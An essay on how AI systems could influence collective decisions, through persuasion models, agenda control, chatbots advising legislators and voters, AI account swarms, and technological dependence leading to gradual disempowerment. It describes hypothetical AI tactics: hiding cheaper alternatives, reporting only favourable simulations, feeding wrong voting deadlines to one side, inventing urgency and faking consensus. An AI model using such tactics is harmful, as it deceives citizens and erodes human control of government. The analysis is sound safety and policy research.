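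The important result would be the gap between how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. If 80% followed the good advice and 40% followed the bad, their judgment would still protect them, but at 80% and 78% it would give them almost no protection. If the trusted-adviser argument is right, this gap will shrink as people use the assistant for longer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the AI won't get people to accept bad advice much more often than the human advisers do.

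Researchers could also vary the sum of money and how surprising the recommendation was. If people followed bad advice with £5 at stake but became cautious at £200, that would be encouraging for decisions about power grids. If the larger sum made no difference, that would be a bad sign, because officials making decisions about a grid usually risk other people's money.

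## How can influence over some people decide a collective choice?

Suppose a campaign uses chatbots to reach 20% of the voters in a two-candidate election and persuades 4% of those to switch sides, and a third of the switchers stay switched until they vote. The campaign has changed 0.20 × 0.04 × 1/3 of the votes, or about 0.27%. Each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by twice as much, about 0.53 percentage points.

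These inputs are illustrative, and the 4% is a share of people who change their vote, not a 4-point shift on an attitude scale.

A push of 0.53 points can change the winner only in a close race. If a candidate were equally likely to finish anywhere from 10 points behind to 10 points ahead without the push, the push would turn a loss into a win about 2.7% of the time.

Many elections depend on close results in a few places. Imagine a parliament with 100 seats and 50,000 voters in each. One party wins 52 seats, three of them by fewer than 200 votes. If 100 of its voters in each of those three seats had switched to the runner-up, the party would have lost its majority, although only 300 of 5 million voters had changed their minds. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush carried Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so 269 Bush voters switching to Al Gore could have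 reversed the result. It is hard to know beforehand which places will be that close. It is much easier to see whose vote matters in a committee that splits five to four.

All this assumes that the evidence and the options on the ballot are fixed. A system that helped design either one could have more influence than the number of votes it switched would indicate.

### Steering a judge with true evidence

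*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt and will convict if that estimate reaches 50%. By law, the prosecutor must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags all the guilty and also three in seven of the innocent. For 100 such defendants, the results are:

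| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the defendant | 30 | 30 |
| Test clears the defendant | 0 | 40 |

If the test flags a defendant, the chance of guilt is 30/(30 + 30) = 50%, just enough to convict. So the judge convicts 60 of the 100, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to win convictions. She wouldn't do better by ignoring the test and acquitting everyone, because she would then be right only about the 70 innocent defendants. If she follows the test, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

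No test could win the prosecutor more than 60% of his cases. A rational judge's beliefs after a test must average out to her belief before it, which here is a 30% chance of guilt. If the test leaves her at least 50% sure of guilt for a share *p* of defendants, then *p* × 50% can't exceed 30%, so *p* can't exceed 60%. The prosecutor's highest possible conviction rate is therefore the judge's starting belief divided by the belief she needs to convict. If she had to be 90% sure, he could win only a third of his cases. If she had to be 50% sure but started with a one-in-a-million suspicion, he could win at most two in a million.

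Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the prosecutor more, as long as the judge reasons correctly. In their model, even a superintelligence couldn't exceed this limit. To do so in reality, it would have to exploit undeserved trust or mistakes in people's reasoning.

In the energy ministry example, the software's maker could gain the same advantage by designing the safety trial. Suppose the minister thinks the software has a 30% chance of being safe, and will sign the contract if that chance rises to 50%. Safe software always passes the trial. Dangerous software passes three times in seven, because the trial takes place in mild weather. The minister would sign 60% of the time, and half of those contracts would be for dangerous software, even if the trial report were entirely accurate.

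### Private messages to many voters

A large electorate ought to be harder to mislead than one judge. According to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority in a very large electorate will almost certainly choose it.

*Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) shows how a social media platform could overturn this result. The platform wants option A to win and sends each voter a private message. If A is better, everyone reads "A is better". If B is better, each voter has a 70% chance of reading "A is better" and a 30% chance of reading "B is better". The voters know this rule and reason correctly.

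After reading "A is better", a voter who had leaned towards B should give A a 54% chance of being better, and a voter who had leaned towards A should give it 64%, so both vote for A. When B is better, about 70% of voters still get this message and follow it, so the majority is almost always wrong. One voter deciding alone would have a 30% chance of choosing B.

The platform can make A win even when its false messages favour B more often than A. In a second scheme, it wrongly recommends B 47% of the time when A is better, and wrongly recommends A 43% of the time when B is better. An auditor who only counted the false messages would conclude that the platform supported B. The messages are so unreliable that voters who lean towards A still vote for it after reading "B is better", but they are just reliable enough to win over voters who lean towards B and read "A is better". At most 31% of voters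 end up choosing B.

Gradwohl and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee a win for A if each voter's own information is right more than about 71% of the time. Voters could also compare messages. In the first scheme, the platform sends "B is better" only when B is better, so one voter who received it could warn everyone else.

Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, consider a large election in which voters have different preferences and different information, and each chooses whichever option seems better. They prove that a persuader can achieve any result in some equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which nobody would gain by changing their own vote. The persuader doesn't need detailed knowledge of the voters. According to an earlier working paper with the same title, the method also works in committees with as few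 as 15 members. However, the proof shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and the same messages might also be compatible with a pattern of voting that defeats the persuader.

### A majority that votes for its own loss

A persuader can also exploit differences in what voters want. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters, A, B and C. Suppose they are regional governments voting on a joint plan to automate their power grids. If the plan passes, one region will get the control centre and gain 1.1 units, while the other two will each lose 1. Each region is equally likely to get the centre. If they reject the plan, nobody gains or loses anything.

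| Centre goes to | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Region B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Region C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 | −0.9 |

Without further information, each region expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, so all three vote no. If a study showed where the centre would go, the two losing regions would vote no, and the plan would still fail.

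Now suppose the study reveals only one region that won't get the centre, picked at random from the two losers. If it rules out C, then A and B each have an even chance of getting it and an expected gain of (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05, so they vote yes and outvote C. Whichever region the study rules out, the other two pass the plan.

The plan therefore always passes, and each region gains 1.1 a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise. Before the study, every region should expect to lose 0.3 on average from it. They would all be better off with no study or a complete one, even though what this study reports is true and each region votes sensibly given what it knows.

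A unanimity rule would block the plan. The payoffs always add up to −0.9, so the three regions' expected payoffs must too, whatever they jointly believe about the centre. At least one region must therefore expect to lose, and it will vote no. A two-thirds rule wouldn't help, because two of the three regions are enough to meet it.

This protection depends on all three regions seeing the same evidence. Suppose an adviser writes to each of them privately. The region that will get the centre always receives good news. The two losing regions both receive good news half the time and both receive bad news otherwise. A region with good news has an even chance of getting the centre, so it expects a gain of 0.05 and votes yes. The plan therefore passes unanimously half the time.

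A careful region would realise that its yes matters only if the other two also vote yes, which means they have received good news as well. Its chance of getting the centre is then back to one in three, so it should vote no. Regions that showed each other their letters would reach the same conclusion. Unanimity is therefore a much better safeguard when people compare what they have been told.

### What higher thresholds protect against

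Alonso and Câmara prove more general results about a persuader who wants a proposal to pass and designs evidence that every voter sees. If the proposal needs *k* votes, at most *k* − 1 voters can expect to benefit from the evidence. In an assembly of 101 members that decides by simple majority, at least 51 members gain nothing on average, and they may lose. If the vote must be unanimous, no voter loses on average, because the persuader has to satisfy all of them.

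Raising the threshold also forces the persuader to provide better evidence, since weak evidence no longer wins enough votes. How much voters benefit depends on how far they agree:

- Suppose all members agree that the grid plan is better the safer the software is, though they disagree about how safe is safe enough. If most would reject the plan without evidence, a majority do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority.
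- If they also agree on how safe is safe enough, every member does at least as well each time the threshold rises, all the way to unanimity.

However, a high threshold can block good proposals. When members disagree about how safe software must be, unanimity lets the strictest member reject software that the others would be right to want. Each member may then prefer an intermediate threshold.

Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters who kept simple majority rule would stick to a policy of rejecting any proposal that comes without a complete investigation. Once a fairly good study suggested that a proposal would probably benefit most of them, the majority would want to pass it.

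High thresholds also help anyone who wants to prevent a decision. In a parliament of 100 members, 50 can block a proposal that needs a simple majority, but 34 can block one that needs 67 votes. In their *On-Line Appendix*, Alonso and Câmara treat persuading voters to keep the status quo as the same problem as persuading them to change it, with the two options swapped. Software that already ran the grid could therefore benefit from a supermajority rule if parliament tried to remove it. To guard against this, parliament could set a high threshold for handing over control and a low one for taking it back.

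### Choosing the options and their order

Someone who decides which proposals people vote on, and in what order, may not need to change anyone's mind. Political scientists call this agenda setting. Suppose three ministers have to decide how to run the grid, which now has human operators. Their rankings follow a pattern from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which uses letters for the options.

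| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Keep operators | Full automation | Night automation | Software advice |
| Minister 2 | Night automation | Software advice | Keep operators | Full automation |
| Minister 3 | Software advice | Keep operators | Full automation | Night automation |

The chair, who has no vote, wants full automation. She first proposes that software advise the operators, and ministers 2 and 3 prefer this to the present system. She then proposes automating the grid at night, and ministers 1 and 2 vote for that over software advice. Finally, she proposes full automation, ministers 1 and 3 vote for it over night automation, and she closes the meeting.

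Every proposal won a majority, yet all three ministers would rather have kept the operators. If the chair had allowed another vote, they could have gone back to where they started. The majority's preferences run in a cycle, so the result depends on where the voting stops.

When policies differ in two or more respects, such as cost and safety, there is almost never a policy that no other can beat by majority vote. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when there is no such policy, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The proof applied to voters who prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended it to much more varied preferences, and noted that the final policy can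 be one that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

### When the agenda setter's power shrinks

Real chairs rarely have this much power. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the assumptions behind McKelvey's picture of an all-powerful chair. The chair must know how everyone would vote, be able to put the present policy first in the order of voting, and be able to make any number of proposals, however different from one another. Members must be willing to vote for even a tiny improvement and must not look ahead to later votes.

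A superintelligence might predict members' votes much better than a human chair, but rules of procedure could still limit it. British and American parliamentary practice normally puts the present policy last in the order of voting. If the ministers' final vote had to be between keeping the operators and the remaining alternative, full automation would lose three to nil, and only software advice could win.

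The chair also has less power when members' views are fairly evenly balanced around a centre. Feld and colleagues plot each member's favourite policy as a point on a map. They draw every line that has no more than half of these points on either side, then find the smallest circle that touches or crosses all those lines, called the yolk. A single vote can't move policy farther from the yolk's centre by more than twice the yolk's radius.

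For example, suppose the radius is 1 and the current policy is 2 units from the centre. The chair would need at least 14 votes to reach a policy 30 units from the centre, and her proposals would have to swing back and forth across the map, which members would probably notice. A rule against large changes would slow her further. If no proposal could be more than 6 units from the current policy, a vote starting 10 units from the centre would move policy outwards by less than 0.6 units. Moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes.

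Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, particularly when there are many voters. Agenda setting of this kind is therefore more dangerous in a small, divided committee than in a large assembly.

Members who look ahead can protect themselves if the chair must announce all her proposals in advance. The best result she can then get from the three ministers is night automation. But Ali and colleagues prove that this protection can disappear if she chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

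Suppose the ministers know that there will be exactly three votes. If they reject software advice in the first, the chair will propose it again in the second, and they will accept it and then move to night automation in the third. If they accept software advice in the first vote, they will end with full automation. Ministers 1 and 3 prefer full automation to night automation, so they vote yes, knowing the result. All three would rather keep the operators than have full automation, but they can't count on one another to keep them, because ministers 2 and 3 would choose software advice over the operators in a last vote.

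The chair can always get her favourite policy this way if enough votes are held and if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. Ali and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds in the standard model when policies differ in at least three respects. It also holds if she can attach payments to her proposals, unless some member has a veto.

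A deadline can also increase a committee chair's influence. In earlier models that Ali and colleagues discuss, members can reopen the question indefinitely, which severely limits the chair. A chair therefore has a reason to invent a deadline, and an AI system that drafts a committee's options would have the same reason to say that a decision is urgent.

Agenda setting and persuasion are connected. Schnakenberg (2015) studied an expert who knows more than the voters about a proposal and advises them before they vote. He proved that under any voting rule that allows cycles, such an expert can leave all the voters worse off on average.

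### What the models assume

These are mathematical results about idealised voters, but the basic persuasion model has some experimental support. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, participants played senders and receivers. As the model predicts, senders chose noisy tests and receivers acted in line with the results.

The prosecutor succeeds only if he commits to a test in advance and the judge knows which test he chose and believes the reported result. These conditions are realistic for a registered drug trial, but less so for an AI system that could run a hundred simulations in private and report only the most favorable result.

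*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a report whose reader can't tell whether it is genuine or says whatever a leader wanted. In the judge example, suppose the prosecutor secretly replaces 10% of the test results with a false "guilty". This wrongly flags 7 of the 70 innocent defendants. If he makes the genuine test a little stricter, so that it flags only 23 of the other 63 innocent defendants, the total is still 30 and he still wins 60% of cases. But if he replaces more than three in seven results, he flags more than 30 innocent people even if the genuine test is perfect. The judge should then ignore every "guilty" result, so the prosecutor wins no cases.

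The basic model also assumes that the prosecutor and judge start with the same beliefs (common priors). If the judge instead thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, the prosecutor's usual test raises this to only about 37%, and she never convicts. A test that flags a quarter of innocent defendants would persuade her. If 30% of defendants are guilty, he would then win 47.5% of cases instead of 60%. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief and has to allow for misjudging it. A superintelligence that could infer people's beliefs accurately would have less need to do this.

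Different starting beliefs can also encourage people to share evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people disagree, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A minister who sincerely believes in a policy may therefore welcome a fair test of it.

The most important assumption is probably that there is only one sender. Suppose a defence lawyer can order her own test after the prosecutor's. The judge thinks each of the 60 defendants the prosecutor flagged is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The lawyer could choose a test that proves one of them guilty and reveals nothing more about the rest. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, which is about 49%, so the judge acquits them all and the prosecutor gets one conviction. Competition from the lawyer therefore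 gives the prosecutor a reason to run a perfect investigation from the start, which shows the judge exactly who is guilty, wins 30 convictions and leaves the lawyer nothing to add.

Competition also helps in other models. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rival senders who each want the receiver to choose their own proposal reveal more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver deals with only one sender but can choose which. If the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's aims, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information. Wu and Ye found that two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

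But competition between persuaders doesn't always bring out the truth. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2022), in *Public Persuasion in Elections*, identify conditions under which the best strategy in a large referendum is to reveal moderate facts and censor extreme ones, whether there is one persuader or several. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosing evidence is costly, adding another persuader can leave the listener worse off, because each persuader may disclose less.

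Schnakenberg (2017), in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, compared three remedies for harmful expert advice: competition between experts, voting on one issue at a time, and allowing experts to say only whether they support a proposal. None removed the problem entirely, but limiting experts to a yes or no prevented the worst manipulation while keeping the useful advice.

The benefits of competition also depend on who the competitors are. The defence lawyer helps the judge because she wants the opposite result and can run her own tests. If two rival parties use assistants built on the same AI model, and that model has a hidden preference about the grid, neither assistant has a reason to expose the other, so voters effectively hear from only one sender on that question.

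## Through which channels could a system steer voters and governments?

AI systems already summarise bills for legislators, answer voters' questions about candidates and write posts for political campaigns. A superintelligence could reach the people who make political decisions through the same channels. It could also steer those decisions without persuading anyone, by changing the drawbacks of the options or by becoming indispensable to a state.

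### Advice to officials

Some state legislators in Kansas use chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote, and others use them for quick background on unfamiliar subjects, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). The legislature has no rules about this. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican representative, said that chatbots had given him invented information, especially about case law, and urged colleagues to check their work two or three times. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat, prefers to read the testimony herself. When a legislator reads only the summary, the chatbot determines what is left out.

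Staff in the US Congress also ask chatbots to draft bills. Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel, who turn policy ideas into legal text, complain that they often spend longer repairing these drafts than they would need to write a bill from scratch. Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag*, a Swedish summary of reporting by Politico, and Stan's *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (2026) both report this complaint. In June, one representative's office published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded:".

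Some of the errors would have political effects. If a draft defines "state" as one of the 50 states, it can exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a federal programme. If nobody notices the definition, the exclusion takes effect without anyone having to argue for it. The House lawyers notice such things, but they received 72% more requests in 2025 than two years earlier. If the number of lawyers stayed the same, each request got about 42% less of their time. It is unclear how much of the increase in requests came from AI.

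Government departments have gone further than individual legislators in using AI. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, to help cut regulation by a third. The software searches existing laws and can propose new text. The company says the US Department of Education also uses its tools, and the Trump administration reportedly plans to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini.

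There is less public evidence about armed forces. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reports that Anthropic's work with the US Department of War in 2025 included collaboration with the National Security Agency. This shows access, but it doesn't show that commanders act on a model's advice. In the same year, President Trump banned government agencies from doing business with "woke" chatbots, and White House officials tested models with questions such as how many genders there are. The US government already cares about a model's political slant, but tests like these can only find a slant on subjects the testers think to ask about.

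Having several offices review a proposal also offers less protection if they all rely on the same AI model. Suppose five offices judge whether the grid software is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving dangerous software. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly approve it less than 1% of the time. If all five adopt the answer of one AI model with the same error rate, they will all wrongly approve it 10% of the time. The minister will also be more confident after five favourable reviews than after one, although the five contain no more information.

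Real offices would fall somewhere in between, because they ask different questions and hold different documents. The model's unintended mistakes might therefore vary between offices, but a deliberate slant would not. Sharing a model would help investigators, who could compare its answers to different offices and look for a pattern.

### Information for voters

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) puts the figure at 8%, from a survey of 5,273 adults later that month. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots, so its figure excludes those who only planned to and may exclude people who read AI summaries in a search engine. Two in five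 of the 8%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

Chatbots often get the details of voting wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead a voter to, for example, miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary web version.

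As a rough estimate, Pew's percentages imply that in a state with 5 million adults, about 160,000 would ask a chatbot how to register or vote. If each asked one question, about 9,400 would get an answer that could mislead them, though many would also see the correct deadline elsewhere. Random errors affect supporters of both candidates, but a system that gave the wrong deadline only to people who seemed to support one candidate would take votes from that candidate without changing anyone's opinion. There is no evidence that any of the tested chatbots did this.

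A chatbot can also influence voters by how it frames an issue. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a journalist asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude gave a lot of useful information but concluded that the measure was about giving candidates more funding choices. The journalist, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money. Neither description is false, but seeing only one of them might well change how a person votes.

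NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, warned that a chatbot might still select facts that reinforce a voter's existing views. The voter would then become more confident without learning much. This would strengthen existing opinions on both sides more than it would move votes to one candidate.

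A model would need a slant of its own to push people consistently in one direction, and it can acquire one from its training data. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train language models. When researchers trained openly available models further on this material, the models became more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders, without any instruction to persuade users. This is evidence about what models write, not about how much it changes readers' opinions.

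Such a slant would probably have a smaller effect per conversation than chatbots had in most persuasion experiments, where researchers told them to argue for one side. The effect could still add up, because the slant would affect everyone who used the model and few of them would expect an argument.

### Public debate

People also judge political questions by what others seem to think. An AI swarm, a group of many coordinated AI-run accounts that pose as separate people, could exploit this. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, vary what they write while pursuing a shared goal, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

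Older influence campaigns had to pay people to run fake accounts. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran such accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Simple automated accounts are cheaper than paid staff, but platforms can catch them because they post similar things at similar times. AI-written accounts could each have their own style and schedule.

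A swarm of AI-run accounts could create a false consensus. The accounts join separate communities and behave like ordinary members for months. They then post the same claim in each community, worded the way its members talk, and like one another's posts. To members, it looks as if people similar to them agree on the claim, even across party lines. Some members repeat it, and eventually journalists or politicians mistake it for public opinion.

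This could mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a local councillor initially thinks it equally likely that most residents want the grid automated and that most don't. If most do, each resident's post has a 60% chance of supporting automation, and if most don't, a 40% chance. The councillor reads ten posts, seven of them in favour, and assumes that each came from a different resident. On that assumption, there is an 84% chance that most residents want automation. But if one swarm wrote six of the seven favourable posts, only four of the ten posts came from residents, three of them against, and the chance is about 31%.

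The swarm could also wait to post heavily until just before a vote, leaving less time for the persuasive effect to fade as it did in experiments. And it could influence the advice AI systems give. The *Science* paper discusses the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models.

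In their later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues distinguish four levels of AI involvement in influence campaigns:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
2. People direct a set of fake accounts with different AI-generated personalities.
3. AI agents adjust their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less human supervision.
4. AI agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

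There is good evidence for the simplest kind of campaign. In one state-backed operation, the number of articles rose when it began using AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Another report identified a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI to post on X. In experiments, small models on ordinary computers have written short political messages in the voices of different characters. But there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale, and Schroeder and colleagues consider the fourth level speculative. They expect mixed teams to come first, with AI supplying volume and people supplying local knowledge, real accounts and judgment.

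Limited internet access restricts a swarm's direct reach. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed. But the people online include many of the journalists, civil servants and politicians who shape national debate. A swarm could reach them first, and radio stations could then repeat its claims to people who are offline, without the clues that might have revealed their origin.

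People may also become harder to fool. The *Science* paper notes growing scepticism towards unverified content and a possible return to trusted news outlets. But people who suspect that every stranger is a bot may also dismiss real protesters, and some operators might welcome exposure for this reason.

### Influence without an argument

A system that designs technology can change a political decision without changing anyone's beliefs about the issue. Suppose parliament would pay up to £50 million a year extra to keep human operators in charge of the power grid. The operators cost £30 million a year more than automation, so parliament keeps them. An AI system then designs cheaper software, the difference rises to £60 million, and parliament switches to automation. Its members value human control as much as before, and nobody has misled them.

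Human inventors do the same thing all the time, and it isn't manipulation in the usual sense. It would become manipulation if the system had also found a cheap way to keep the operators and hidden it. But even a completely open system would have a lot of influence if it did most of a country's engineering. If a year of its work could make either plan £40 million cheaper, its choice of project would decide the vote.

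The decision may also be hard to reverse. Suppose that ten years later, after several blackouts, parliament would pay £80 million a year for human control, which is £20 million more than the extra running cost. By then the operators have retired and the control rooms have closed, and rebuilding them would cost £500 million. Parliament would need 25 years to recover that money, so it might reasonably keep a system it regrets choosing.

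A supplier that nobody can replace also has influence, even if it makes no threats. If one AI system ran the grid, tax collection and hospital bookings, ministers who wanted to restrict it would have to consider what might stop working. No state is known to depend on AI this much, but the AI industry shows how quickly people can hand over a kind of work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers could presumably go back to writing code themselves, but much more slowly.

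Research can make one policy look inevitable in a similar way. If an AI system runs a hundred studies on improving grid software and two on training better operators, automation will probably have the longer record of falling costs and solved problems. The alternative will look risky mainly because there is so little research on it. Even if every study were accurate, an official who compared the evidence fairly would still favour automation.

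Expectations can have the same effect. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a healthy bank that fails because customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. If young engineers expect software to run the grid, few will train as operators. In ten years there may be too few operators to run it without software, and the forecast will have come true partly because people believed it.

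Jedlička also discusses the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. This describes parliament's first decision about the grid fairly well, but it fits the decision ten years later less well because going back would cost £500 million.

### How one kind of dependence could lead to others

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to take it. Voting and consumer choice give people some control over governments and markets. The paper argues that people have even more influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

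If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might likewise lose little by ignoring voters.

If people lose some control of the economy, culture or the state, they could lose more control of the other two. Suppose AI companies replace many workers. The companies then have more money for lobbying and advertising, while the workers have less money and can no longer strike. Laws and public attitudes become more favourable to automation, and the companies grow richer still. Nobody has to plan this, because companies automate to keep up with their competitors and governments permit it to keep up with other countries.

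Attempts to fix one problem may create another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden from one system to another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work. It could regulate AI-made media to protect the public from manipulation, but this would give it power over the information citizens use to judge it. Giving voters more direct power would help only if their opinions were still largely their own.

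In the milder version of this future, elections continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. American legislators and their staff already use chatbots for drafting and for questions about case law, though human lawyers still check the bills.

Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Teams that defer to their assistants might win because they work faster. If so, more and more of the important work would reflect the assistants' values, even though every team still included a person.

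### Who would lose power?

The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the scenario depends on either misaligned AI or a small group of people gaining too much power. When wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. Presidents and heads of companies could ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. The author guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

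In his reply, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit doubts that people who formally own or run something will keep controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name. Medieval kings could strongly influence those taxes and spend the money, but the present king can't do either. AI systems might similarly earn money in people's names while giving them little say in how.

Another participant in the discussion objected that British kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and his son James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up the rest of their powers peacefully, but only after such conflicts. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as an example of gradual, unnoticed change. Kulveit's narrower point still holds, because an office can keep its title and ceremonies long after it has lost its power.

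Kulveit also asks whose wishes a government's AI systems would follow. If they served the state as an institution, elected leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the president could become a dictator. The critic replies that leaders would foresee the first problem and change the systems' goals. The difference may not matter much to ordinary voters, who would lose influence in both cases. The critic accepts that this could happen and calls it concentration of power.

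Leaders might also give up control knowingly. In the same discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a person who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards. If enough people took such deals, others might have to do the same to keep up. But an obedient AI system could compete just as hard for an owner who kept the final say, so keeping control wouldn't obviously be a serious handicap.

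Jedlička objects instead that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose their jobs or their influence organise, strike, vote for new parties and sometimes riot. A theory in which society slides towards disaster without serious opposition is therefore incomplete. He expects people's anticipation of very powerful AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before such AI exists.

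There are already signs of opposition. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults in the October AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought that either major party had an advantage in handling AI, so it is hard for voters to act on this concern when choosing between candidates. Opposition would also be less effective if people organised it on platforms full of AI-run accounts, or once the state no longer needed their work.

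### Handing over decisions by choice

People might also openly choose to let a superintelligence make some decisions for them. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about this. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* describes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. The Straits Times quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's "agency and control and voice" was "a terrible sales pitch".

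Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea" and called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He argued that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should refuse even if the promise is true, which he doubts. He accused some unnamed AI chief executives of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without doing anything different in their products.

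Earlier remarks had made Amodei's position less clear. According to The Straits Times, he told The New York Times in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when decisions put lives and safety at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans, though this doesn't mean he wanted it to happen. In his November post, he distinguished AI that runs the world from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

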